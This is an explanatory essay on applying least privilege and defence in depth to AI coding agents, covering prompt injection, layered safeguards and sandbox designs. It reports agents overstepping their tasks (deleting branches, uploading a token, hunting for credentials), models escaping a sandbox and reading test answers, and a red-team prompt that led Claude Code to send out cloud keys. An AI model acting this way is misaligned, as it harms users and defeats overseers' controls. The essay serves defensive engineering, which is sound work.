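# Defence in depth and least privilege in AI-assisted software development

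## What a coding agent can reach, and two principles for limiting it

A coding agent is a language model that uses a program to read a code base, run commands and edit files. Developers use such agents to fix faults, write tests, install packages and prepare software for release. The same access lets an agent delete files, leak passwords or publish broken code, either by mistake or because someone has tampered with what it reads. Engineers use two principles to limit the damage. Least privilege means giving a program or user only the access its task requires. Defence in depth means using several safeguards, so that if one fails, others can still prevent or limit the harm. Both principles are much older than language models. Least privilege took shape on the shared computers of the 1970s, and defence in depth developed in trench warfare and then in nuclear engineering.

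### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model as a prompt. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back. The turn ends when the model replies with a message instead, which may be after hundreds of tool calls.

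Suppose a developer starts an agent on a laptop, in the folder of a web service, and types "fix the failing test", referring to a test of the login code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for another coding agent, lists the likely steps for an almost identical request: run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The developer chooses none of these steps. The model proposes each one and the harness carries it out, which is why *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) calls the harness the natural place to govern what an agent does.

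The loop also puts trusted and untrusted text in the same prompt. Bouras and colleagues count the developer's request, the system prompt and the developer's private settings as trusted. They count file contents, command output and any configuration that a contributor to the project can change as untrusted.

### What the agent inherits

Claude Code's documentation is blunt about the terminal: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The agent's commands run under the developer's account, so the operating system grants them the developer's rights. Suppose the developer has set up no permission rules and no sandbox (a restricted environment, enforced from outside the program in it, that limits files, network and system calls). The agent's access and the needs of the task then look like this:

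| On the laptop | What the developer's account allows | What fixing the test takes |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Reading and changing every project on the disk | Reading one project, changing a file or two |
| Home folder | Reading and changing documents and settings | Nothing |
| SSH keys, which open other machines and the code host | Logging in wherever the developer can | Nothing |
| Cloud keys | Creating, changing and deleting servers and databases | Nothing |
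| Network | Contacting any address | Nothing, unless a package is missing |
| Right to push code | Changing the team's shared copy | Nothing until the developer has read the fix |

The middle column shows ambient authority, which is access a program has because of who started it or where it runs, without anyone having granted it for the task. Bouras and colleagues write that a program with this access can act on a resource just by naming it. Security researchers have long called a program that others can steer into misusing such access a confused deputy. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access in the middle column if it were compromised or mistaken.

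Tokens for online services further widen the gap between what an agent can reach and what its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, the code-hosting service, with an older type of access token. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools on that repository. The token gives it access to every repository the user can reach and to roughly 40 tools for working on them, including 16 that can make changes.

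### From the laptop to production

An agent's work has effects in several places besides the laptop. The repository holds the team's shared copy of the code and its history. A package registry is a public store from which projects install other people's code. A build runner is the machine or container that automatically compiles, tests and publishes software. Production is the set of live systems that customers use.

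The developer, or the agent, pushes the login fix to the repository. The build runner fetches it, installs packages from the registry, runs the tests and, in many teams, sends the result to production. An edit on a laptop can therefore run on live servers without any further command from the agent. The runner often holds publishing rights that the laptop lacks, and *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes build pipelines as amplifying an agent's privilege for this kind of reason.

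Some agents run on a provider's servers instead of the user's laptop. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, when Claude runs code in Anthropic's chat product, it uses a container (an isolated set of processes that shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host). Files there last for one session, and Claude cannot reach the user's machine. Anthropic calls the blast radius minimal, but concedes that what the agent can do is just as limited because it has no lasting workspace.

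Stray credentials can connect environments that a team believes are separate. In *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), Salomon, Shaked and Noga, who work at a security company, describe three developers who had switched off approval prompts (requests for a person to allow an action before the agent takes it). Their development environments also held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in production. These were scratch tables that the developers had just made and meant to rebuild, and no production data was lost. But nothing in the set-up distinguished scratch tables from critical ones. The case is anonymous and its records are confidential, so it illustrates the risk but does not show how often this happens.

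### Where harm comes from

The login repair could go wrong for several unrelated reasons, the first of which is helpfulness. An overeager action is a step the agent takes to help its user without the user's authorisation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal log. One agent deleted remote branches of a repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted changes to a production database. An agent also met a login error partway through its task and began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens, which could easily happen after a failing test. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a measured rate of up to 17.1% for harmless but out-of-scope actions under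 realistic prompts.

Honest mistakes look similar from outside, but they happen because the agent has the facts wrong. For example, an agent might reset a database that the whole team is using after mistaking it for a private test copy.

In prompt injection, an attacker deliberately causes the error by placing text in what an agent reads to divert it from its user's task to the attacker's. Bouras and colleagues open with a scenario close to the login repair, in which a tampered test file prints an official-looking notice asking for a new signing key to be added to the source code, and the attacker knows the key. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) attributes the weakness to the model's inability to distinguish the user's instructions from instructions embedded in data.

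A misaligned model would pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in its account of auto mode that it had not seen this in practice. In its later account of containment, it reported that some Claude models left a sandbox to complete a task and others searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It is debatable whether this was overeagerness or something worse.

The remaining causes lie outside the model. A careless user asks the agent to skip an annoying check or approves a command without understanding it, and a malicious one asks it to do harm. A compromised package can do harm even if the model behaves well, because its code runs with the developer's rights as soon as the agent installs it or runs the tests. Anthropic points out that the operator of a tool on a remote server can change it after the developer has approved it.

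### Why limits on access work whatever the cause

Each of these causes has its own remedy. Developers can train models to ask before acting, and they can filter suspicious text, vet packages and teach users. Limits on access apply later, when an intention or an error would become a file read, a network connection or a command. An agent cannot leak cloud keys that are not in its environment, whatever the cause of the attempt. Rashidi argues that a perfectly aligned model can still do something dangerous if nothing around it constrains its actions, and that an attacker who has taken control of a model gains nothing if the system refuses the action.

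An exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026 gives this argument some empirical support. A researcher persuaded an employee to launch Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine set-up work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude Code sent the credentials 24 times. The model's safeguards checked actions against what the user wanted, and the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have prevented the leak, by blocking the outgoing traffic and keeping the credentials folder out of reach. The exercise is weak evidence of how often agents leak secrets in general, but it shows a case in which better judgement about the user's wishes would not have helped.

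Risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic writes that training has made failures less likely, while the potential damage grows with every new ability and permission. A year earlier, the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It now does so routinely.

### Least privilege

The classic statement of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of its eight design principles for shared computers is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

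A companion principle is to deny access by default and grant it through a list of permissions, rather than allow everything except a list of exclusions. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) observes that coding agents routinely reverse this default, since they start with access to the user's files, credentials and network.

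Organisations have rarely achieved least privilege even without agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows over-privileged. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) attributes this to companies giving people access by job role, because nobody could reissue a person's permissions for every task. But an agent's task arrives as text, so a program can work out the permissions when the work begins. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly calls for access that is based on the current task and changes with it.

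It is hard to give an agent only the permissions it needs. Parkinson and colleagues note that when a program predicts the permissions for a task, they can be too narrow or too broad. A token that can only read one repository is enough to summarise its issues, but not to repair the build in the next task. If the agent has to ask each time it needs more access, users tend to approve broad requests to get on with their work. Agents also don't reliably limit themselves to the tools they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

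Even perfectly scoped permissions can't prevent every harmful edit, so another safeguard has to catch the rest. The login repair requires write access to the login code, which is where an attacker would want to put a back door. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that, under their own permission system, an injection can misuse authority that the agent legitimately holds.

### Defence in depth

In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publication *Defense in Depth*, agency historian Thomas Wellock traces the phrase to the French and German armies of the First World War, which replaced a single front line with a deep system of connected trenches and strong points. Engineers at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, spoke of "lines of defense": trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. The earliest nuclear use of "defense in depth" that Wellock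 found dates from 1958. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

Nuclear engineers developed the metaphor of defence in depth into a method. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report from the International Atomic Energy Agency, puts preventing accidents first and limiting their consequences second. It describes five levels of defence, from sound construction to emergency response outside the plant, each of which takes effect if the one before it fails. The levels should be independent, so that one fault does not disable several. The report also says that having several levels does not justify running a plant with one of them missing.

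By February 2000 the US military's Joint Staff was applying defence in depth to computer networks, in a brochure that compares networks to medieval castles with ditches, rings of walls and defenders who could fight back. The Joint Staff warned that using the same method at every barrier may fail against varied attacks, and called for detection and reaction as well as protection.

For the developer with the failing test, some safeguards make a failure less likely, such as a model trained to distrust instructions in files. Others limit how far a failure can reach without preventing it, such as a token for a single repository. Logs, code review and saved copies help people detect and undo a failure. Strength in one of these three aims does not make up for weakness in another. Salomon and colleagues argue, for example, that better monitoring can leave an agent's excessive access unchanged. The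 aims can also conflict. When Anthropic put its desktop agent in a virtual machine to limit its reach, companies' security software could no longer monitor the agent's activity.

Undoing covers the least of the three. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can reverse a bad change to the login code in seconds. It doesn't save a copy of a remote database or live deployment, so the developer depends on permission rules that apply before the agent acts on them.

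## What theory predicts about stacked defences and narrow permissions

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a team puts three safeguards between a coding agent and the team's production servers. The first lets through 20% of dangerous actions, the second 10% and the third 5%. An action causes harm only if all three miss it. If their failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by another, the chance that all three miss a dangerous action is 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

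The same safeguards can do much worse. If the two weaker ones also miss everything that the best one misses, the joint miss rate is 5%, fifty times higher, and the team gains nothing from the weaker two. The joint rate can't exceed 5%, because anything that gets past all three safeguards must get past the best one. Failures can also coincide less often than they would by chance, and if no action gets past all three, the joint rate is zero. From the individual rates alone, the team can conclude only that the joint rate is between 0% and 5%.

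Advice on layering tends to omit how much each layer helps, or as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Multiplying the layers' failure rates is a tempting way to estimate this because the product shrinks so fast. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion, assuming their failures are independent.

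Adding layers also increases false alarms, because any single layer can block a harmless action. If three layers each wrongly block 5% of harmless actions, independently of one another, together they block about 14%.

### Why safeguards fail together

Software engineers learned long ago not to trust calculations that multiply failure probabilities as if the failures were independent. They had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a test by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would allow, because people with similar training had made similar mistakes in the same hard parts of the problem.

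Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this research to attacks on computers. They call claims of independent failure "rarely (if ever) correct", though they add that several versions together were still much more reliable, on average, than one. Their model starts from the fact that some attacks are harder to catch than others. Two safeguards may fail independently on any particular attack and still fail together over many attacks, because both struggle with the same hard ones. Averaged over all attacks:

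joint miss rate = (miss rate of A × miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance is positive when safeguards A and B tend to miss the same attacks, and negative when each is strong where the other is weak. In some of the software experiments, the covariance was much larger than the product.

In an invented example, two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions on average. A safeguard with a weak spot reaches that average by missing 91% of one kind of dangerous action, which makes up a tenth of the total, and 1% of the rest.

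| Where the safeguards are weak | Joint miss rate, usual mix of actions | Joint miss rate, attacker picks the kind |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak on the same kind | 8.3% | 83% |
| Equally good on every kind | 1% | 1% |
| Weak on different kinds | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The right-hand column shows what an adaptive attacker can do. An average miss rate is calculated for some usual mix of actions, but attackers choose their own. An attacker who finds a weak spot that the defences share will exploit only that. When the defences have different weak spots, switching between kinds of action gains the attacker little, unless a single action can exploit both weak spots.

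Defences on a development team's machines may share an ordinary weak spot. Two containers on one host share a kernel, so a single kernel flaw can expose both. If one credential unlocks both the repository and its backups, whoever steals it can delete both. An administrator who controls both the sandbox and the logs can disable them with one wrong setting. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism addresses this problem by minimising the machinery that many users share and all depend on.

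The overlap is harder to see when one model checks another. Using a checker from a different company only partly helps, according to Ghanem, because companies train their models on much the same public code. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) reports that models from different providers make correlated errors, and that models acting as judges prefer their own output. Ghanem also points out that a human reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

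Different threats call for different kinds of separation. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which sit at the top of the system for looking up web addresses. Distance between the servers protects against fire and flood, but not against a back door in software that all 13 run. Attacking all 13 through that back door takes hardly more effort than attacking one. Running different software on the servers reduces that risk. Littlewood and Strigini consider "tailored diversity" better still, in which designers choose each layer for its strength against the threats most likely to get through the others.

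Their model also gives teams a practical reason to measure each safeguard separately for each kind of attack. A team can then take the lower of the two miss rates for each kind and average the results to get an upper limit on the joint miss rate. In the bottom row of the table, that limit is 1%, even if the team doesn't know how often the safeguards fail together within each kind.

### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

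Pairing a fixed rule with a judgement is one way to give two defences different weak spots. A fixed rule, such as "block any address that is not on this list", always gives the same answer to the same request. A judgement comes from a person or a model that reads the proposed action and decides whether it is acceptable.

Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, recommend combining fixed rules with models that look for signs of attack. A program outside the AI model, which they call a policy engine, checks each action against the rules before it happens. In one example, it blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. Engineers can test such a rule in advance, and clever wording in a prompt has no effect on it. Models that look for signs of attack cope better with unforeseen situations, but new attacks can fool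 them, and they offer no guarantees.

A rule can be reliably enforced and still be wrong. Díaz and colleagues describe an agent that reads a document and then sends an email. This is legitimate if the user asked for a summary by email, but it is a leak if an attacker planted the instruction. A simple rule about reading and sending cannot distinguish these cases. Package installation poses the same problem for a coding agent's owner, because a rule that lets the agent install a missing dependency also lets in a compromised package, and forbidding installation blocks both.

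Rules can also be incomplete. A denylist covers only the dangerous commands its author thought of, and Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 real denylists in which at least 69% proved fragile. Every enforcement mechanism in Rashidi's survey assumed an honest policy author, and none dealt with mistakes in writing the policy.

### Complete mediation and the confused deputy

A permission rule has no effect on an access that the system doesn't check. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore call for complete mediation, which means checking that every access to every object is authorized. They say this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and they advise caution about reusing the result of an earlier check, because someone may have withdrawn the permission since.

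Coding agents make complete mediation difficult. The harness can check each tool call, but a call that runs the test suite may open hundreds of files without going through the harness, so the operating system or a sandbox has to check those accesses. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Sapien* about a permission system they built at Google. A rule can check the recipient and amount when a tool sends money, but when a tool runs arbitrary code, the rule would have to work out what the code does.

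A system that checks every access can still approve one it should refuse. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, kept usage statistics in a file in its own folder, so staff had given it permission to write to that folder. The billing records were in the same folder. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the request, found that the compiler had permission to write there, and let it overwrite the records.

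Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission over the folder. The compiler had no way to specify which of them a request relied on. The code for writing output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when someone later gave the compiler the extra permission. Tymshare first let programs choose between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. By then the rules for opening a file had become complicated, and every new permission created security holes in programs that had been secure, while every new restriction broke legitimate programs.

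Hardy was persuaded by a remedy called the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. The user would hand the compiler a ticket for the output file. Someone without a ticket for the billing records could not direct the compiler to them just by naming the file.

A coding agent is in a worse position than the compiler, whose programmers knew which file name came from the user and which was their own. An agent's prompt mixes the developer's words with text from other sources, and *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) notes that by default the agent keeps all its access even when an attacker may be controlling it. If a tampered file contains a request for the developer's cloud keys and the agent complies, the operating system checks which account the agent is using but not who wrote the instruction. If the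 agent held only a capability for one repository, it could not reach the keys.

### When nobody can list the access in advance

Someone has to know which permissions an agent needs before granting them. A compiler needs the same kinds of file every time, but what an agent needs to fix a failing test depends on the cause, which might be a typing error, a missing package or a setting in another project. *Progent* (2025) observes that an agent's needs depend on both the task and what it learns along the way, so writing a policy by hand for every step is impractical.

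Saltzer and Schroeder called changing permissions during the work "a severe complication". To find out whether a user can read a file, an administrator must also check whether that user can change the file's permissions, and then who can change that right. An agent that can edit its own permission settings effectively holds every permission those settings can grant.

Fixed permissions avoid this but have to cover every task the agent might receive. Tiffany and colleagues compare a request to refund someone with a request to summarise an inbox. A fixed rule that allows payments exposes the user to theft while the agent summarises the inbox, and one that forbids them blocks the refund. Díaz and colleagues therefore want permissions "dynamically aligned" with the agent's purpose and the user's current intent.

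In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) propose doing this by having a model write a policy for each task when the request arrives, and having ordinary code enforce it. *Sapien*, a later system they helped build, can also make permissions depend on earlier steps. For the refund, the agent must first read the list of transactions, and may then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in it.

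The obvious objection is that the model may misunderstand the task. Tsai and Bagdasarian accept that a policy is only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants and what the work requires. They also let that model see only trusted text, so that an attacker cannot influence the policy. This makes it harder for the model to foresee work that depends on untrusted text, such as a request to follow whatever instructions are in a bug report. Trusting more text would improve the policies but give attackers more ways to influence them. Tiffany and colleagues add that a vague request produces a broad policy.

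Such mistakes can be hard to spot. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes policies that pass every check of their form but have the wrong meaning. In one example, a rule meant for "the assigned nurse" gave access to all nurses. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) warns that a model may confidently approve a dangerous policy because it cannot recognise gaps in its own knowledge.

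Using one model to restrict another also brings back the problem of shared failures. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the policy writer never reads untrusted text and has one short, well-defined job. That answer works well for prompt injection but less well for an ambiguous request, which both models read. In their tests, the same model did both jobs, and agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without a policy. Díaz and colleagues ask for an enforceable maximum on an agent's permissions. If the policy writer cannot raise that maximum, a wrong inference cannot widen access beyond it.

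### Miss rates and overlaps have to be measured

The theory does not supply the numbers that go into the formula. Littlewood and Strigini concede that the chance of missing each possible attack cannot be known in practice, and that good design depends on better measurements. More than twenty years later, *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* still lists as a key unanswered question whether an agent's layers of protection fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

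Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards miss the same actions, using 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a safeguard should block. A set of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4% of those 560, and a model acting as judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two model judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, compared with the 1.1% expected under independence.

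A safeguard's performance on its own was also a poor guide to its value in a stack. When Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, the rule set's own misses fell by a fifth, but the pack caught no dangerous actions that a panel of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, yet it caught a few that the panel had missed.

These results fit the theory well, but the figures depend heavily on the test cases. The rule set's developers tuned it on one of the three collections of actions and patched it after seeing another. On the third, which covered areas the rules did not target, such as cloud accounts and databases, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions. No attacker adapted to the safeguards during the test, and Yang warns that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

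## How process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines confine an agent

The fixed rules in Yang's experiment did worst on kinds of action their developers had not targeted. A sandbox avoids this problem because it does not have to recognise dangerous actions.

A program opens a file or a network connection by sending the kernel a request, called a system call, and the kernel decides whether to carry it out. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel receives the agent's system calls. Process sandboxes and ordinary containers use the host's kernel and add rules to it. Google's gVisor inserts a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program. A virtual machine has its own kernel. More separation usually requires more time and memory, and it also makes it harder for the agent to reach the files and tools it needs.

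Most public information about these designs comes from the people who built them. Their documents explain which guarantees the builders intended and what they gave up to get them, but can't establish whether those guarantees hold under attack.

### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox starts a command with fewer rights than the user has. The command still runs on the developer's own machine, with the same kernel, installed tools and project folder. Any program it starts inherits the restrictions, so when an agent runs the login tests in a sandbox, anything the tests launch is restricted too.

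On macOS the usual mechanism is Seatbelt. A tool writes a profile of permitted and forbidden operations, and the kernel enforces it. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, but the coding tool Cursor still uses it. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, explains why Cursor rejected the alternatives. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, and programs the agent had written or altered could then have inherited Cursor's trust. Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs. Virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory.

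Developers build Linux sandboxes from separate tools and kernel features. Bubblewrap uses a kernel feature called namespaces to give a command its own restricted view of the file system. Landlock limits which files a process can read or write and, in newer versions, which network ports it can connect to. Seccomp blocks chosen types of system call. Cursor combines Landlock and seccomp, but a seccomp filter can't easily identify the file a call refers to. Cursor therefore finds every file that the user wants to hide from the agent and covers it with a locked copy. Betts and colleagues report that this step is the slowest part of their Linux sandbox.

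Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux to sandbox commands. According to the May 2026 text of Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a sandboxed command can write only to the working folder by default, but it can read the whole computer except for certain excluded folders. Secrets elsewhere on the disk may therefore be readable, and only the limits on network access stop a command from sending them away. Anthropic warns that file limits and network limits are effective only together.

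Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow its permission rules instead, and when Claude controls the screen it works on the user's real desktop. Some programs, including Docker, don't work in the sandbox, so users can exempt them. By default, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, so a team that misses the warning won't know it has lost this layer of defence. Administrators can change this setting.

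An agent that can write only to the project folder can still affect things outside it, because some project files hold commands that other programs run later. For example, Git runs scripts called hooks when a developer commits or pushes code, and those scripts run outside the sandbox with the developer's full rights. Cursor blocks writes to hooks and to several kinds of editor settings. The code editor Zed doesn't let an agent request write access to the hooks folder.

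Every system call that the rules permit still reaches the host's kernel, which runs the whole machine, so gVisor's introduction for security researchers describes a program confined this way as "only one system call away from host compromise". A filter is tightest when its author knows exactly which calls a program needs, which is realistic for a single web server. But a coding agent may run any compiler, package manager or test suite, and a filter broad enough for all of them leaves most of the kernel exposed.

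*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a newer Linux design for confining the many short commands that agents run, without needing administrator rights. The kernel uses Landlock and seccomp to directly enforce rules that can be settled in advance, such as which folders a command may read. If a rule depends on what the command does, such as which address it tries to contact, the kernel pauses the system call and refers it to a supervisor program outside the sandbox.

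The supervisor can also tighten the rules partway through a task. For example, installing packages requires network access, but the tests that follow may not, so the supervisor can withdraw access for the rest of the run when the test runner starts. This partly solves the problem of not knowing in advance which permissions a task will need, although someone still has to decide which events should trigger a change. Wang and Zheng caution that a program's name is only a signal to tighten the rules, and that the kernel's restrictions are what confine the agent.

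Sandlock adds little overhead. On one workstation it added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a simple command, while the same command took about 44 times as long in a Docker container as in Sandlock. Redis, a database, ran as fast in Sandlock as without it, but at about 76% of that speed in Docker. Calls that go through the supervisor are slower. A small network exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20, but this hardly matters when a request to a language model takes 0.1 to 10 seconds. Wang works for the company that develops Sandlock, and the paper calls its evaluation preliminary.

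### Building a sandbox for Codex on Windows

In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes the design of a process sandbox in unusual detail, including the failed attempts. When Wiesen joined OpenAI's Codex team in September 2025, Windows users could either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or let Codex run everything without restriction. The team wanted the default that Codex already had on other systems, where commands can read almost any file, write only in the workspace and use the internet only if the user allows it.

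Three mechanisms built into Windows looked suitable for confining Codex, among them AppContainer and Windows Sandbox. AppContainer provides a real boundary, but Microsoft designed it for apps whose needs are known in advance, whereas Codex runs shells, Git, Python, build tools and whatever else a task requires. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine with its own desktop, provides a stronger boundary, but Codex has to work with the developer's actual files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include the feature.

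The third mechanism, Mandatory Integrity Control, assigns each program and file a level of trust and stops programs from writing to files at a higher level. The team could have run Codex at a low level and relabelled the workspace to match. But that would have opened the workspace to writes from every low-trust program on the machine, not just Codex.

The team therefore built its own sandbox, and at first tried to do so without asking users for administrator rights. Windows gives each user and group a security identifier, and each file has a list of the identifiers that may use it. Software can also create identifiers that belong to no real person. Codex created one called sandbox-write and gave it permission to change files in the workspace. It then ran each command under a write-restricted token, a record of the command's identity and rights that makes Windows check every write twice:

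1. The account that runs the command must have permission to write to the file.
2. At least one identifier on a short list in the token must also have permission. The list includes sandbox-write.

When the agent edits the login code, both checks succeed. When it tries to change something in the developer's documents folder, the first check succeeds because the developer owns the folder, but the second fails because nobody gave sandbox-write access to it. Codex also explicitly denied sandbox-write access to a few places inside the workspace, including Git's folder and Codex's settings folder. Reading a file required only the ordinary check, so commands could still read whatever the developer could.

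The network limit was much weaker. Windows Firewall could have enforced one, but firewall rules generally require administrator rights. The first version instead changed settings that common tools read, so that their connections would fail. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". Commands still had the developer's network access, and any program that ignored the settings could use it. Some harmless programs ignore them, and a malicious one could be written to do so.

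Even with administrator rights, the team couldn't simply add a firewall rule for sandboxed commands, because a rule can apply to a user or a program but not to an identifier in a restricted token. A rule for the developer's account would have affected the developer's own programs too. A rule for Codex would have missed the Python and Git processes it starts, while a rule for Python would have blocked the developer's other Python programs.

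In the redesign, Codex runs commands under separate Windows accounts. It creates one with network access and one without, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from the offline account. The double check on writes remains. Wiesen acknowledges three drawbacks. Users now need administrator rights for the initial setup. The new accounts can't automatically read the developer's files, so Codex has to grant them read access to common folders, which it does in the background because it can be slow. Codex also needs a helper program that runs under the sandbox account to launch each command.

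Windows enforced the write limit from the start, but the first version relied on programs to comply with the network limit. The team found this weakness by examining the design, without waiting for an attack, and after the redesign Windows enforced the network limit too.

In June 2026 Microsoft announced a more general solution, Microsoft Execution Containers. Developers specify what an agent may reach, and Windows enforces those limits (Microsoft, *Windows platform security for AI agents*, 2026). The first preview offered process isolation, which suits quick coding commands, and session isolation, which gives the agent its own account and separates it from the user's desktop and clipboard. Microsoft planned to add small virtual machines later for riskier work. Millward (2026) reported in October, in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, that the system had become generally available.

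### Containers and gVisor

A container starts from an image, which is a packaged copy of the files and programs it needs. Processes inside have their own file system, process list and network, plus access to any host folders that someone has mounted (made available inside the container). A container protects secrets better by default than a process sandbox with broad read access, because the developer's home folder is absent unless someone mounts it. But the container's system calls still go to the host's kernel.

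Coding agents often need to build and run containers themselves. Connecting an agent's container to the host's Docker service is a convenient way to allow this, but it removes most of the confinement. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that the connection would give the agent full access to the user's environment.

gVisor keeps the container format but changes which kernel answers the system calls. Its main component, the Sentry, is a reimplementation of much of the Linux kernel that runs as an ordinary, restricted program. When a process in the sandbox asks for its own identification number, for instance, the Sentry looks it up in its own table without involving the host. For some other requests it makes a limited number of calls to the host's kernel, but it never simply passes on a call from the sandbox.

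According to gVisor's introduction, an attacker would have to exploit flaws in both the Sentry and the host's kernel to escape, and the two share no code. This is a form of the diversity that Littlewood and Strigini recommended. The introduction also states that gVisor doesn't protect against attacks that infer secrets from the processor's behaviour, or against flaws in the software that starts the container. An attacker who takes over a program inside the sandbox also gets whatever access the sandbox has, so if the sandbox holds a cloud key it doesn't need, gVisor won't stop the attacker from using it.

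gVisor's cost depends on the work. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no penalty for calculations or raw memory access, because the processor runs those instructions directly. Programs that make many system calls or small file and network operations slow down much more. The guide's tests mostly use an old and particularly slow way of intercepting calls, so they probably overstate the cost of the current default. Even so, the pattern matters for coding agents, because installing packages and building software involves a lot of small file operations.

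A full virtual machine reserves memory and has to start a complete kernel. gVisor does neither, but a program running in it can't use any Linux feature that gVisor's developers haven't reimplemented.

### MicroVMs

A microVM uses fewer resources than an ordinary virtual machine because it leaves out most of the emulated devices. It still has its own kernel, and a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, separates it from the host. An attacker who takes over that kernel must still get through the hypervisor to reach the developer's machine.

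*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) runs each job in its own Firecracker microVM, which starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds. The microVM has no network card, so programs inside it can communicate with the outside only through a few channels that the host controls. Tracekit Box copies the project into the microVM but leaves out Git's folder and common kinds of credential file. When the job ends, the agent's changes come back as a patch, and a program outside the microVM approves or rejects each changed file before it reaches the developer's copy.

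Docker Sandboxes run each coding agent in a microVM with its own kernel and Docker Engine, so the agent can build containers without reaching the host's Docker service. The agent can act as administrator inside the microVM because Docker relies on the hypervisor to contain it.

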